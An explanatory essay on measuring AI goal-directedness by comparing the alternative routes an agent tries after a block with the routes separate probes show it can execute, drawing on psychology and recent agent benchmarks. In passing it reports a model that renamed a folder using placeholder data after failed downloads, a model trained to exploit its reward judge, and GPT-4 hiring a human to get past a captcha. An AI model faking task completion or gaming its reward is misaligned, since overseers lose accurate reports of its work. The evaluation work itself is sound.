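# Scoring the alternative routes an agent tries against the routes it can execute

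## Why a more skilled agent tries more routes

When something stops an agent (anything that acts, such as a person, an animal, or a computer program that issues commands and receives the results) from reaching a goal in its usual way, the agent may try other ways. A more skilled agent has more ways to try, so if it tries many, the reason may be skill, drive, or both. Observers often treat the number of ways tried as a sign of how strongly the agent pursues the goal, but they can't separate drive from skill using that number alone. They also need to find out what the agent can do and compare what it tried with what it could have tried.

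William James gave a classic statement of the idea behind this reading in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings scattered on a table fly to a nearby magnet, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card forever and never go round its edge. Romeo also moves straight toward Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds a way round. He keeps the same end and changes his path as often as he must, while the filings follow a fixed path, and whether it reaches the magnet depends on accidents. James took the choice of means to an end as the criterion of mind and used it to decide which kinds of action his book would cover.

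He also discussed experiments on frogs that raise this difficulty. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If that foot is then amputated, the frog will often use its left foot instead. The physiologist Eduard Pflüger and the writer George Henry Lewes argued that a mere mechanism would not do this, since pulling one trigger of a double-barreled gun does not fire the other barrel. But sometimes the frog moves only the stump. That frog may have no purpose, or it may be unable to reach its right knee with its left foot.

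People dispute whether trained AI systems have real goals that drive what they do or only learned habits that look like goals from outside. Nate Soares, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, proposes rerouting as the test. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he counts an AI as wanting an outcome, "in the behaviorist sense", if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, whatever is or isn't going on inside it. *Resources for Chapter 3*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses "want" in much the same way, for a system that steers toward certain outcomes and adapts when circumstances change. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), reject goal realism, the view that goals are fundamental to explaining what a system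 does. They defend goal reductionism, the view that training gives a system many heuristics that apply in particular contexts, which people may or may not find it useful to sum up as a goal. A reductionist can accept that a system gets round obstacles, since its training data may be full of people doing so. A count of routes therefore cannot settle the dispute by itself, and it is even weaker evidence if it mostly reflects how much the system knows how to do.

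### What the count depends on

Suppose a locksmith and a novice have each locked themselves out of their homes. The locksmith tries to pick the lock, then to slip the latch with a strip of plastic, then to lift a window out of its track, then to drill the lock. The novice tries the back door and the windows, then stops. The locksmith has tried more routes, but it would be odd to conclude that the locksmith wants to get inside more, because the locksmith also knows how to carry out more of them.

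The number of routes a person tries depends first on what they know, which determines which ways in occur to them. Their skill determines which of those they can carry out. A novice may have watched a film about lock picking and still be unable to open a lock. The situation then removes some of the options. A locksmith whose tools are locked in the hall can neither pick nor drill, and a lease may forbid drilling. The strength of pursuit then determines how many of the remaining routes the person tries before giving up. If a child is alone in the house, both the novice and the locksmith will try more routes than they would on a warm evening with a café across the road, but the locksmith still has more routes to try.

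The chain predicts a higher count for the more skilled agent only while the attempts keep failing. A locksmith who picks the lock in thirty seconds has tried one way in, while a struggling novice may try three. In ordinary life, then, skill can lower the count, and it raises the count when something keeps blocking the routes the agent tries.

Situations can also add options, which stories about AI sometimes leave out. According to the test transcripts reviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), researchers told GPT-4 to hire a human, told it that it had an account on the website TaskRabbit, and gave it a false name and a credit card. They also nudged the model when it lost the thread. In a widely told version of the story, GPT-4 couldn't solve a captcha and came up with the idea of hiring a human itself. An observer who credited the model with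 discovering this way round the obstacle would be counting an option that the prompt had supplied.

Capability confounds attempts to measure goals from behaviour, because an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this point in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, and write that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to agents. In their experiment, a language model steered through a grid toward a marked square, and the share of its moves that were optimal fell as the grids grew larger and the walls denser. The instruction to reach the square stayed the same, so anyone who treated accuracy as a measure of drive would have to conclude that the model cared less about the square in larger grids. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the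 Eye of the Beholder*, raise a different worry about behavioural definitions. The measure they examine most closely gives strange results in some cases and cannot be computed in others.

An agent can have the skills that a count of routes depends on without the drive to use them all. A person can know how to pick a lock, slip a latch and drill a cylinder, and still go home after the first of them fails. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) build on this separation between skill and drive in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use the capabilities one has, and they object that task performance arguably reflects capability more than goal-directedness. Soares ties the two more closely. He holds that success at long-horizon tasks, such as a large engineering project, and behaving as if one wants things are "more-or-less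 the same fact", since long projects keep going wrong and only something that keeps returning to its target will finish them. That is plausible for long projects, but it doesn't follow for the narrower skills counted here.

Language models can produce solutions that they rarely choose. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave four models logic puzzles with two, four or six valid solutions and asked for any one of them, at least 32 times per puzzle. Each model kept returning to a favourite. On the six-solution puzzles, the solution that comes last in name order appeared on average only 4 to 10 percent of the time. But when added facts ruled out every other solution, average success was between 95 and 100 percent, for rare and common solutions alike. The added facts also make a puzzle easier, so this does not prove that the models had considered and rejected the rare solutions.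 It does show that a model's choices are a poor guide to what it can produce. Strength of pursuit did not seem to determine the favourite, but the order of presentation had a large effect. When the prompt set out the values in reverse order, the share of answers going to the solution that an orderly search would now reach first rose by 42 to 49 percentage points in the three main models.

### Terms

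The *outcome* is the end state that all the routes under study lead toward. For the locksmith and the novice, it is being inside the house. A *route* is one way of bringing about the outcome, with a stated rule for telling it apart from other ways.

The rule matters because agents often vary what they do without changing anything important. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), a study of agents that work through a computer's command line, counts any repetition of a failed strategy as a retry, including a superficial variant that keeps the failed assumption. GPT-5.4-mini retried at least once in 15.2 percent of its runs under changed conditions, and after one retry its next step was another retry half the time. Counting attempts alone would credit the model for these retries. *Beyond One Path* (2026) reports similar behavior in eight frontier models on a benchmark called MUTATE. When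 one problem-solving principle was blocked, the models switched to a different tool that worked by the same mechanism. The rule determines whether such a switch counts as a new route.

A *block* is a change that stops a route from working while the outcome stays reachable or appears to. Without that condition, giving up could not be distinguished from recognising a hopeless case. *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test for agents that call software tools, meets the condition by always leaving at least one workable path open. Before each task begins, it selects a set of useful tools to disable and does not tell the agent which ones.

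The *demonstrated repertoire* is the set of routes that separate tests have shown an agent can execute, and *breadth*, written K, is the number of routes in it. We call it "demonstrated" because an agent may have abilities that no test has revealed. (Hou and Tang use "breadth" to mean the effective share of a puzzle's solutions that a model's answers cover.) The *available set* contains the routes in the repertoire that are also present, permitted and within the agent's resources in a given trial. When our locksmith's tools are in the hall, the repertoire stays the same, but the available set is smaller until someone fetches them.

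The *residual* is the difference between agents in route switching that remains after an analyst has accounted for breadth. Possible causes include strength of pursuit and a fixed order of search, like the one that seems to govern the puzzle answers.

### The procedure

The correction for skill takes five steps, in this order.

1. Fix the list of routes. The experimenter names the outcome, states the rule for telling routes apart, and writes the list down before seeing how any agent behaves.
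2. Probe each route. A *per-route probe* directs the agent to one route and records whether it can carry that route out. The routes that pass make up the demonstrated repertoire, and their number is K.
3. Run blocked trials. These are *free trials*, meaning that the agent chooses its own route. The experimenter blocks one or more routes and records which others the agent then tries.
4. Compute a score. The simplest is the *tried-to-available ratio*: the number of distinct available routes the agent tried, divided by the number of routes in the available set. On this score a novice who tries everything within reach can come out ahead of a locksmith who stops early.
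5. Interpret it. The experimenter compares agents, looks at the residual, and asks what besides drive might explain it.

No published study appears to have carried out all five steps on AI agents and reported the score. The full procedure is therefore a proposal, though researchers have used several of its parts for other purposes.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) lists valid strategies for each of 80 mathematics problems, combining reference solutions with sound new ones, but the list doesn't show which strategies a particular model can execute. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of office-software tasks, includes a fourteen-item checklist on which a grader marks, for example, whether an agent retried the same action, switched to a different tool or abandoned its approach. The checklist records what the agent did after trouble, but not which other routes it could have executed. On MUTATE, the best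 model scored 53.6 percent for discovering paths, against a human average of 79.9 percent. The gap alone doesn't show whether the model couldn't execute the missing paths or could but never tried them. Testing the model on each route separately would help to find out.

The closest precedent is the work of Everitt and colleagues. In one of their tasks, a model has to divide a set of blocks into two towers as close to equal in height as possible. In a separate test, they repeatedly asked the model whether it could think of one more way to divide the blocks, and recorded how many ways it came up with. That number closely resembles breadth, and they measured it in the same model whose behaviour they later judged. But they used it, along with other measured abilities, to simulate how well the model could have done on the task, and scored the towers it actually chose against that. Because the score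 is based on the result, a model that considered only one division and happened on the best would do as well on any single run as a model that worked through them all.

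## Deciding what counts as one route

Counting routes requires deciding where one route ends and the next begins, and that decision can change the score even when the agent's behavior stays the same. Suppose a locksmith can get into a house by picking the lock, slipping the latch, lifting out a window or drilling the lock. She tries the first two and gives up, so her tried-to-available ratio is two out of four, or 0.50. A second observer, who knows more about locks, counts picking as three routes because the locksmith used a hook, then a rake, then a pick gun. The list now has six routes, of which she has tried four, so her score is 0.67.

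Splitting can also lower the score. If the second observer had instead divided drilling, which the locksmith never tried, into three kinds, the score would have been 2/6, or 0.33. Suppose an agent has tried t of its K routes, and an analyst splits one route into m variants, all of which the agent can execute. If the agent tried every variant, the score becomes (t + m − 1)/(K + m − 1), which approaches 1 as m grows. If it tried none of them, the score becomes t/(K + m − 1), which approaches 0. An analyst who can split any route can therefore give this locksmith almost any score.

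The score becomes less reliable if the analyst uses one list of routes in the probes, which set the denominator, and a different list in the free trials, which set the numerator.

| List in the probes | List in the free trials | Locksmith's score |
|---|---|---|
| Four routes | Four routes | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Six routes | Six routes | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Four routes | Six routes | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| Six routes | Four routes | 2/6 = 0.33 |

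In the third row she seems to have tried every option, although she never tried the window or the drill. If she had picked the lock in five ways, the same mismatch would have given her a score of 1.50, which is impossible because a share can't exceed 1.

The analyst also has to fix the rule before running either kind of test. Someone who writes the list after watching the trials will probably split the routes the agent tried too finely, because the recordings show them in detail, and leave each untried route as a single entry. This raises the score. The analyst could also let the probe results influence the rule. If the locksmith fails with the rake and succeeds with the hook, an analyst who hasn't yet decided whether these are one route can count them either way, which changes K.

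### Wording, tools and assumptions

An analyst could separate routes by the wording of the agent's commands, the tools it uses, or the assumption each attempt relies on about how to produce the outcome.

Wording is the easiest of these to automate, but it is a poor guide. In one run from *Agent-Diff*, a benchmark of office-software tasks, the model Kimi K2 had to read a file in an online storage service. The service redirected each download request to another address, but the model's command lacked the option to follow redirects, so every download came back empty. After 15 steps of failed workarounds, the model renamed the folder using placeholder data. A rule based on wording could count each rephrased download command as a new route, although all the downloads failed for the same reason.

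*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared measures of textual variety with people's judgments of whether two correct solutions to a mathematics problem took the same approach. Approaches counted as different if the solutions used different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently, or took a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. Two standard measures, one based on overlapping word pairs and the other on a numerical representation of meaning, sometimes missed a real difference in approach, because solutions to the same problem restate the same conditions and set out their answers in the same form. They also mistook rewording for a new approach. After small changes, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, solutions with the same approach were scored as further apart than solutions with different approaches.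 A wider group of measures could usually tell a set of solutions with one approach from a set with two, but did much worse at telling two from three or three from four, the range in which many route counts will fall.

Training can make a model's solutions more varied in wording but less varied in approach. Lee and colleagues examined DIVER, a training method that rewards a model for producing correct solutions that differ from one another in their text or equations. Between training steps 25 and 100, 80.6 percent of the gain in textual variety came from pairs of solutions that shared an approach. Before training, 16 correct solutions from a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, covered 2.30 approaches on average. That average fell to 1.79 after ordinary training and to 1.52 after training with the reward for textual variety. Someone who counted routes by wording could have concluded that the model trained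 with this reward was exploring more.

A rule based on tools avoids some of these errors but makes others. The recovery checklist in *Agent-Diff* helps to show where, because it labels a switch of tool separately from a change of strategy, in which the agent abandons its approach. It also distinguishes an unchanged retry from a retry with adjusted settings. A language model judge applied the labels to each recorded run.

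In one run, gpt-oss-120b tried to give a task high priority by entering the word "HIGH". The software returned a message that the value had to be a whole number, and the model later guessed 3, when the right value was 2. This guess was a modified retry, so it doesn't count as a new route. In another run, Claude Haiku 4.5 searched for a set of files and found nothing, so it listed the folder's contents and found all eight. This does count as a new route, because the first attempt relied on the search function and the second relied on the files being in that folder.

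The judge found at least one kind of recovery in 3,625 runs. Of these, 49.8 percent included a modified retry, 12.1 percent an unchanged retry, 40.8 percent a change of strategy, and 7.6 percent a switch of tool. Even if every run that switched tools also changed strategy, at least four in five of the runs that changed strategy did not switch tools. Counting tools would have missed those changes of strategy. It would also overcount routes on MUTATE, where some tool switches kept the same mechanism.

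These percentages don't count routes, because a run with five changes of strategy gets the same mark as a run with one. The label also doesn't define where an approach ends, so the judge has to decide. A model that fails more often has more occasions to change strategy. Llama 4 Scout, the weakest of the nine models on the benchmark, had the highest rate of changed strategies at 65.7 percent, compared with 38.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2, the strongest.

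The third rule groups attempts by what would have to be true for them to work. The hook, the rake and the pick gun all depend on reaching the pins through the keyhole, so they count as one route. Slipping the latch depends on the deadbolt being unlocked, so it is a separate route. This rule best fits the purpose of the score, which is to show whether the agent gave up on one way of reaching the outcome and took up another. It is also the hardest to apply, because someone has to judge what each attempt depends on.

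### How well coders can apply such a rule

*Beyond Accuracy*, the study of 80 competition problems, used a rule of this third kind. Its researchers collected human solutions from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and grouped them into 217 strategies, about 2.7 per problem. They assigned two solutions to different strategies if the solutions had different decisive moves, meaning the steps that give the arguments their structure. They ignored differences in algebra, order of calculation and style of explanation.

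One problem asks how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes, leaving one cube out. One solution uses the fact that each tower matches exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, with the leftover cube on top, and counts those arrangements. Another splits the towers into three cases by the color of the leftover cube and adds the counts. Both give 1,260, and the coders listed them as two strategies. GPT-5.4 then produced a solution that started from all 6,561 ways of coloring eight cubes and subtracted those that used too many of some color. The coders filed it under the method of cases because their notes on that entry already allowed for counting by subtraction, though someone else could reasonably have called it a third strategy.

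Two pairs of human coders worked through 30 of the problems, one pair taking 14 and the other 16. Members of a pair agreed 93.3 percent of the time on whether a given strategy was present. They had often given the same strategy different names, so the researchers matched up the names before measuring agreement. The figure probably reflects whether both coders noticed a strategy more than whether they would have drawn its boundaries in the same place. Lee and colleagues tested agreement on boundaries directly by showing annotators 80 pairs of solutions and asking whether each pair took the same approach. The two annotators who judged each pair agreed on 80 percent of them.

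For the main experiment in *Beyond Accuracy*, the researchers asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 to solve each problem by several distinct strategies. The prompt defined a distinct strategy. Two AI coders then sorted the 924 resulting solutions by strategy and agreed on 85.4 percent, and human coders settled the disagreements. Humans also checked a sample of 261 solutions on which the AI coders had agreed, and chose the same strategy in 84.7 percent of cases, so agreement between two models doesn't guarantee that the label is right. With only four routes on the list, one wrong label can move the score by 0.25.

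One of the study's own worked examples looks like such an error. The problem concerns the area where two triangles inside a regular hexagon overlap. GPT-5.4 divided the overlap into a central triangle and three equal triangles around it. The first strategy on the reference list, breaking the region into simple shapes, includes that division. Both AI coders instead assigned the solution to the third strategy, transforming the whole figure into a simpler one, and the final coding kept that label even though the solution contains no such transformation.

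In another example, the AI coders disagreed about a solution, and the human coders counted it as a new strategy, partly because it showed more mathematical creativity than the nearest entry on the list. Creativity isn't part of the agreed rule, and coders who add criteria in hard cases are no longer applying that rule.

### Routes missing from the list

Gemini produced 184 distinct valid strategies across the 80 problems, DeepSeek 152, GPT 151 and Claude 110. All four fell short of the 217 on the human list, although each solved at least 95 percent of the problems when asked for a single solution. Together, the four models produced 50 valid strategies that were not on the list.

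In one problem, Jerry starts at 0 on the number line and tosses a coin eight times, moving one step right for heads and one step left for tails. The task is to find the probability that he ever reaches 4. The human solutions on the list sort the sequences by the number of heads, sort them by when he first reaches 4, or count them in two other ways. Gemini instead took each path that reaches 4 and ends below it, and reflected the part after the first arrival, which pairs it with exactly one path that ends above 4. Nine paths end above 4 and 28 end on it, so 2 × 9 + 28 = 46 of the 256 paths reach 4. The answer is correct and the method is well known, but an analyst with a closed list, on which only listed routes count, would not have recorded this route.

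A closed list also undercounts some agents more than others. Subtracting the listed strategies from each model's total leaves 34 unlisted strategies for Gemini, 24 for DeepSeek, 21 for GPT and 10 for Claude. (These add up to more than 50 because some models found the same ones.) Ignoring them would discard 18 percent of Gemini's strategies and 9 percent of Claude's. It would also put GPT ahead of DeepSeek, 130 to 128, when DeepSeek leads 152 to 151 on the full count. The undercount varies by subject too, since 36 of the 50 unlisted strategies came from combinatorics and probability and only 3 from algebra. For one combinatorics problem, the human list held a single strategy and the models added four, so a closed list would limit an agent's score on that problem to 0 or 1.

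A human list can also contain strategies that the agents never use, and 42 of the 217 listed strategies were not found by any model. The researchers ran the same prompt twice more on a subset of 20 problems with 55 listed strategies. The total found by Gemini, the strongest model, rose from 35 to 37 and then to 39, or 71 percent. These runs can't show whether Gemini could execute the other 16. But a single run can miss many strategies that a model is able to find, since DeepSeek's total rose from 28 to 36 with one rerun.

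The two reruns found only two unlisted strategies that the four models had not already found on these problems. An experimenter could therefore probably find most of the missing routes by running a few pilot agents first and adding the routes they take to the list. *Beyond Accuracy* revised its list in a small number of cases after the models' answers revealed distinctions or equivalences it had missed. This is sensible for a catalog of strategies, but in a scoring procedure it lets the agents' behavior help shape the list used to judge them, so it is better if the pilot agents are not the ones under test.

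### Splitting, merging and adding routes

Any two attempts differ in some assumption, however minor, so a rule that separates routes by their assumptions needs a limit on how fine those assumptions may get. The blocks the experimenter plans to use can set that limit. Two attempts are different routes if at least one planned block would stop one from reaching the outcome but not the other, and otherwise they are the same route.

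Suppose the planned blocks are glue in the keyhole, a thrown deadbolt and screws through the window frame. Glue stops the hook, the rake and the pick gun but no other way in, so those three tools count as one route. The deadbolt stops only slipping the latch, and the screws stop only entry through the window. None of the blocks stops drilling, so the list has four routes. An experimenter who planned to take away only the hook would split lock picking into two routes. That may be reasonable, but under this rule the experimenter has to decide it openly and in advance.

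When an attempt has several stages, the experimenter should say beforehand which stage decides the route. One problem in *Beyond Accuracy* requires the solver to find a prime number and then use it to find a second number, and the coders compared solutions only on how they found the second. They also judged a solution's strategy separately from its validity, so an invalid solution still received the label of the strategy it attempted. A count of routes tried should likewise include routes the agent tried unsuccessfully.

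Two judges should sort the attempts without knowing which agent made them, and neither should be a model used to reward the agent during training. Lee and colleagues trained a model with a reward based on how many approaches an AI judge identified in its solutions. During training, the variety of approaches fell by 18 percent according to that judge and by 38 percent according to another judge not used in training. They concluded that the model had learned to exploit the first judge's preferences.

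When an attempt fits nothing on the list, the judges should apply the same rule to it. If it counts as a separate route that could bring about the outcome, the experimenter adds it to the list for every agent and probes every agent on it, including those that never tried it. Adding the new route only to the numerator is a mistake. Suppose two agents can each execute four listed routes and have each tried two of them, and the first has also tried an unlisted one. Changing only the numerator would give the first agent 3/4 = 0.75. If both agents turn out to be able to execute the new route, the correct scores are 3/5 = 0.60 for the first and 2/5 = 0.40 for the second. The experimenter should publish these next to the scores on the original list, so that readers can see how much the added route changes them.

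When it's unclear whether two routes should count as one, the experimenter can make two lists before the trials, a coarser one that merges every doubtful pair and a finer one that keeps them separate. Reporting the score under both shows whether a comparison depends on how the doubtful routes are counted. Suppose the coarser list has four routes, and the finer list has six because it counts three ways of picking the lock separately. One locksmith picks the lock in all three ways and slips the latch. Another picks it only with the hook, slips the latch and lifts the window. If both could have executed every route on either list, the first scores 0.50 on the coarser list and 0.67 on the finer one, while the second scores 0.75 and 0.50. When the choice of list changes which agent scores higher, the trials don't support a claim that either tried more of its options than the other.

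## Testing which routes the agent can execute

A finished list shows which routes could lead to the outcome, but not which ones a particular agent can carry out. To find out, the experimenter runs a separate probe for each route.

To test lock picking, the experimenter locks the house, gives the locksmith her tools and tells her to get in by picking the lock. The instruction should name the route without explaining how to carry it out, since telling her where to put the hook would supply part of the skill being tested. The experimenter also closes the other routes by throwing the deadbolt, screwing the window shut and taking away the drill. Otherwise the locksmith might slip the latch, and the experimenter, finding her inside, would credit her with picking the lock. For a software agent, closing a route usually means removing a tool or a permission.

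The experimenter then resets everything and repeats the probe a number of times chosen in advance. Each time, they record whether she got in, whether she used the route they named, and how much time, money or how many steps she used. If she failed, they should also record why. If one locksmith works at the lock for an hour without success and another declines to touch it, neither gets in, but only the first has shown a lack of skill. If the number of successes reaches a pass mark, the route enters the demonstrated repertoire and adds one to K.

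The time, effort and other resources a route requires matter because the available set contains only routes within the agent's limits. If drilling takes the locksmith forty minutes and a free trial lasts twenty, drilling belongs to her repertoire but not to the available set. These demands also affect which routes people choose among those they can execute. Lemaire and Lecacheur, in *Older and younger adults' strategy use and execution in currency conversion tasks*, taught adults new ways of converting between French francs and euros. Both younger and older adults used some of the new strategies more than others, and their preferences were consistent with how easy each one was to execute.

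### Forced and free choice in psychology

The per-route probe borrows from the choice/no-choice method, which psychologists use to study mental arithmetic. Siegler and Lemaire (1997) introduced it in *Older and Younger Adults' Strategy Choices in Multiplication*. In the choice condition, participants solve each problem however they like. In each no-choice condition, they must use one given strategy on every problem. Ideally, each strategy has its own no-choice condition.

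Most earlier research had used free choice alone, which gives biased estimates of how well each strategy works. Suppose a pupil chooses to solve twenty problems in her head, eighteen of them easy, and twenty on paper, eighteen of them hard. In her head she gets 90 percent of easy problems right and 40 percent of hard ones. On paper she gets 95 percent and 80 percent. Overall, she will get about 85 percent right in her head and 82 percent on paper, although paper works better for her on both kinds of problem. If a teacher makes her solve ten easy and ten hard problems each way, she would be expected to get about 65 percent right in her head and 88 percent on paper.

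The same bias can arise between people. Luwel and Verschaffel (2008) explain in *Analysing Strategy Use in Terms of the Four Parameters of Strategic Competence* that a strategy chosen mostly by the most able participants will look more efficient than one preferred by the least skilled. Forced conditions remove both biases because everyone has to use every strategy on every kind of problem.

Siegler and Lemaire ran three experiments in which people aged about 20 and about 70 solved multidigit multiplication problems using mental calculation, a calculator, or pencil and paper. Differences in speed and accuracy between the strategies best predicted how often people chose each one for a given problem, and features of the problem had a separate influence. People also performed better when they could choose a strategy than when they couldn't. These results held for both age groups.

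People who can choose a strategy often save it for the problems it suits, so a probe that forces them to use it can make the strategy look worse than it is in ordinary use. A locksmith who picks only cheap locks may fail a probe that requires picking an expensive one. The experimenter should therefore run the probes on the same locks as the free trials.

*Solving multiplication and division problems* (Fagginger Auer, 2016) applies this method to 162 Dutch sixth graders, who solved three matched sets of eight division problems, such as 850 ÷ 25. The children could solve the first set with or without writing anything down. They then had to solve one set entirely in their heads and another with written work for every problem. The researchers varied the order of these two forced conditions between children so that practice and fatigue wouldn't bias the comparison. They also varied which set went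 with which condition. Mental calculation was faster but less accurate than written work. Children of lower mathematical ability tended to choose badly between mental and written calculation.

The experimenter also has to check that people use the strategy they are supposed to use. This is easy with written work, but many strategies leave no written record. Luwel and Verschaffel asked people how many squares in a grid were colored. As the number of colored squares grows, people who count them take longer, while people who count the empty squares and subtract take less time. Luwel and Verschaffel used these differences in timing to identify which strategy people had chosen, and an experimenter could also use them to check whether a person told to subtract is doing so. For a software agent, the experimenter can check the log of its commands.

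The route score has to take an agent's repertoire from the forced conditions. Psychologists who use the choice/no-choice method usually take a person's repertoire from the choice condition, so it contains the strategies the person was seen to use, and they use the forced conditions to measure how well each strategy works. Doing the same for the route score would be circular, because an agent that could execute eight routes but always used the same one would have a repertoire of one, and would score 1.00 by trying it. Research on division supports using the forced conditions. *Training Can Increase Students' Choices for Written Solution Strategies and Performance* (Fagginger Auer, Hickendorff and van Putten, 2018) cites two studies in which weaker pupils who had solved problems without writing anything down did better when the experimenter required written work, so their free choices had not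 shown what they could do.

Later researchers have criticized the method for offering too few strategies. Caviola, Mammarella and colleagues (2018), in *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems*, point out that every strategy needs its own forced condition, so experimenters usually allow only two or three, which may not include the best strategy for a given problem. In their first experiment, children solved subtraction problems freely and described how they had done it. In the second, other children chose from a longer list based on those strategies. This approach shows more of what children choose, but without forced conditions it can't show how well they would do with the strategies they didn't choose. It also depends on children's reports, and people are poor at reporting quick, automatic steps. With route probes, a longer list means more probes, and twelve routes with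 twenty repetitions each already require 240.

### Solutions a model can produce but rarely gives

The puzzle study by Hou and Tang makes a similar comparison for language models, with the advantage that all the possible answers are known. In its main puzzles, a model must match five items with five values. In one of them, relabeled here with people and rooms, Anna can have room 1 or 3, Ben 1 or 5, Clara 2 or 5, Dan only 4, and Eve 2 or 3, and nobody shares. There are exactly two solutions: Anna 1, Ben 5, Clara 2, Dan 4 and Eve 3, or Anna 3, Ben 1, Clara 5, Dan 4 and Eve 2.

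To cue a solution, Hou and Tang added just enough facts to rule out all the others. For the puzzle above, one fact is enough, such as "Anna has room 1." They usually made eight cued requests for each solution.

On puzzles with six solutions, each model's most frequent solution made up 58 to 72 percent of its valid answers without a cue. If the model had picked the same number of answers at random, that share would have been about 26 percent. On puzzles with two solutions, the share was 78 to 88 percent, against 57 percent for random picking.

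When given a cue, the models averaged at least 95 percent success even on solutions they rarely gave without one. An experimenter who looked only at a few uncued answers would therefore have missed most of the solutions the models could produce.

This is an average over many puzzles, so a model may still fail on particular solutions. The models did worse on a second set of 48 puzzles, written in ordinary language, where average cued success ranged from 77 to 100 percent. But when cued on these puzzles, they produced their less frequent solutions about as reliably as their most frequent ones, and the rates differed by at most 2 percentage points in the three main models. So the lower success rates seem to reflect harder puzzles rather than a special difficulty with rare solutions.

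In another test, the researchers left one of OLMo's earlier answers in the conversation and asked the model again. OLMo became more likely to repeat that answer, by 15 percentage points if it had been generated by taking the most likely option at each step and by 33 points if it was a sampled alternative. Its success rate when cued for the remaining solutions changed by less than 1 point.

In the room puzzle, the cue simplifies the task by removing the only real choice. Once the model knows that Anna has room 1, Ben must have 5, so Clara must have 2 and Eve 3. For puzzles with six solutions, half of the targets needed two or more added facts, which leaves the model even less to work out. Hou and Tang acknowledge that success with a cue shows only that a model can produce a solution when given these facts.

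Another of their experiments partly answers this concern because it gave the models no extra facts about the solution. The researchers told the models what order to consider the items in and what order to try the values in, choosing orders that would lead to a solution the models didn't usually favor. The share of answers giving that solution rose by 39 to 72 percentage points. The instruction still supplied a search method, but the models had to do all the elimination themselves.

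The results apply to routes only by analogy, because the puzzle solutions are different end states, while routes are different ways of reaching the same end state. Cues cause the same problem with routes, since a locksmith who is told to pick the lock no longer has to think of it herself.

### Carrying out a route, naming it and thinking of it

Carrying out a route when someone names it, naming it when asked for options, and thinking of it unprompted are three different abilities. Studies that seem to measure the same repertoire may be measuring different abilities.

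In this procedure, K is the number of routes an agent can carry out when told to. In their block-stacking task, Everitt and colleagues instead counted the ways to divide the blocks by asking the model for one more way, so the count measured how many ways the model could name. The repertoire in a choice condition contains the routes people think of and use unprompted. *Beyond Accuracy* asked its models for several distinct solutions to each problem, so a strategy counted only if the model could think of it on request and carry it out.

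The choice of test can reverse a comparison between agents. For example, a builder and a caretaker are each locked out of the same house. The builder can carry out eight routes when told which one to take, and the caretaker can carry out four. When asked for options, the builder names five of the eight and the caretaker names all four. Over many earlier lockouts, the builder has used four routes unprompted and the caretaker three. This time the builder tries three routes and the caretaker two, all of which they have used before.

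| What the denominator counts | Builder | Caretaker |
|---|---|---|
| Routes carried out when told | 3/8 = 0.38 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Routes named when asked | 3/5 = 0.60 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Routes used unprompted | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/3 = 0.67 |

The caretaker looks more persistent on the first row, and the builder does on the other two. The builder's low score on the first row comes partly from three routes that he could have carried out but didn't think of, even when asked. Missing those routes doesn't show a lack of drive.

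Counting only the routes an agent uses unprompted would avoid that mistake but bring back the circularity, because an agent that always gives up early will have used few routes and will score well for it. Counting the routes it names is a reasonable compromise, but a named route should count only if the agent also passes the probe for it. People can name routes they can't carry out, as a novice might after seeing lock picking in a film. Asking for a list can also affect the agent's performance. When Hou and Tang asked models to write out every solution and then choose one at random, OLMo's share of valid answers fell by about 20 points.

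The procedure therefore keeps K as the number of routes the agent carries out when told to, because this count depends least on which routes occur to the agent. The experimenter should also ask the agent to list its options, but only after the free trials, so that the question can't influence them. The report should then include a second score that uses the number of options listed as the denominator. If the second score is much higher than the first, as it is for the builder, much of what looked like giving up was a failure to think of the remaining routes.

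### How many successes count as a pass

An agent rarely succeeds every time or fails every time, so the experimenter needs a pass mark, and with only a few repetitions a route can easily be misclassified. If the mark is at least four successes in five tries, a route that works half the time will pass 19 percent of the time, because 6 of the 32 equally likely sequences meet the mark (five with four successes and one with five). If an agent has ten such routes, about two will pass by luck.

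The table compares that mark with a mark of sixteen successes in twenty tries, which is the same proportion. It assumes that the tries are independent.

| True success rate | Chance of passing 4 of 5 | Chance of passing 16 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 53% | 24% |
| 0.8 | 74% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 96% |

The longer test is much better at rejecting routes that work half the time and slightly better at accepting routes that work 90 percent of the time. Even so, the chance of rejecting at least one good route grows with the number of routes tested. If an agent has six routes that each work 90 percent of the time, the chance that all six pass the four-of-five test is only about 60 percent.

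Eight successes in eight attempts at a route support only the claim that its true success rate is above 0.69, at the usual one-sided 95 percent level. A route with a rate of 0.69 would succeed eight times in a row about 5 percent of the time (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). Supporting a claim that the rate is above 0.9 would take 29 successes in 29 attempts. This limit applies to individual solutions in Hou and Tang's study, where most solutions had eight cued requests. The averages are much more secure, because a model with eight requests for each of 288 solutions has 2,304 requests in total.

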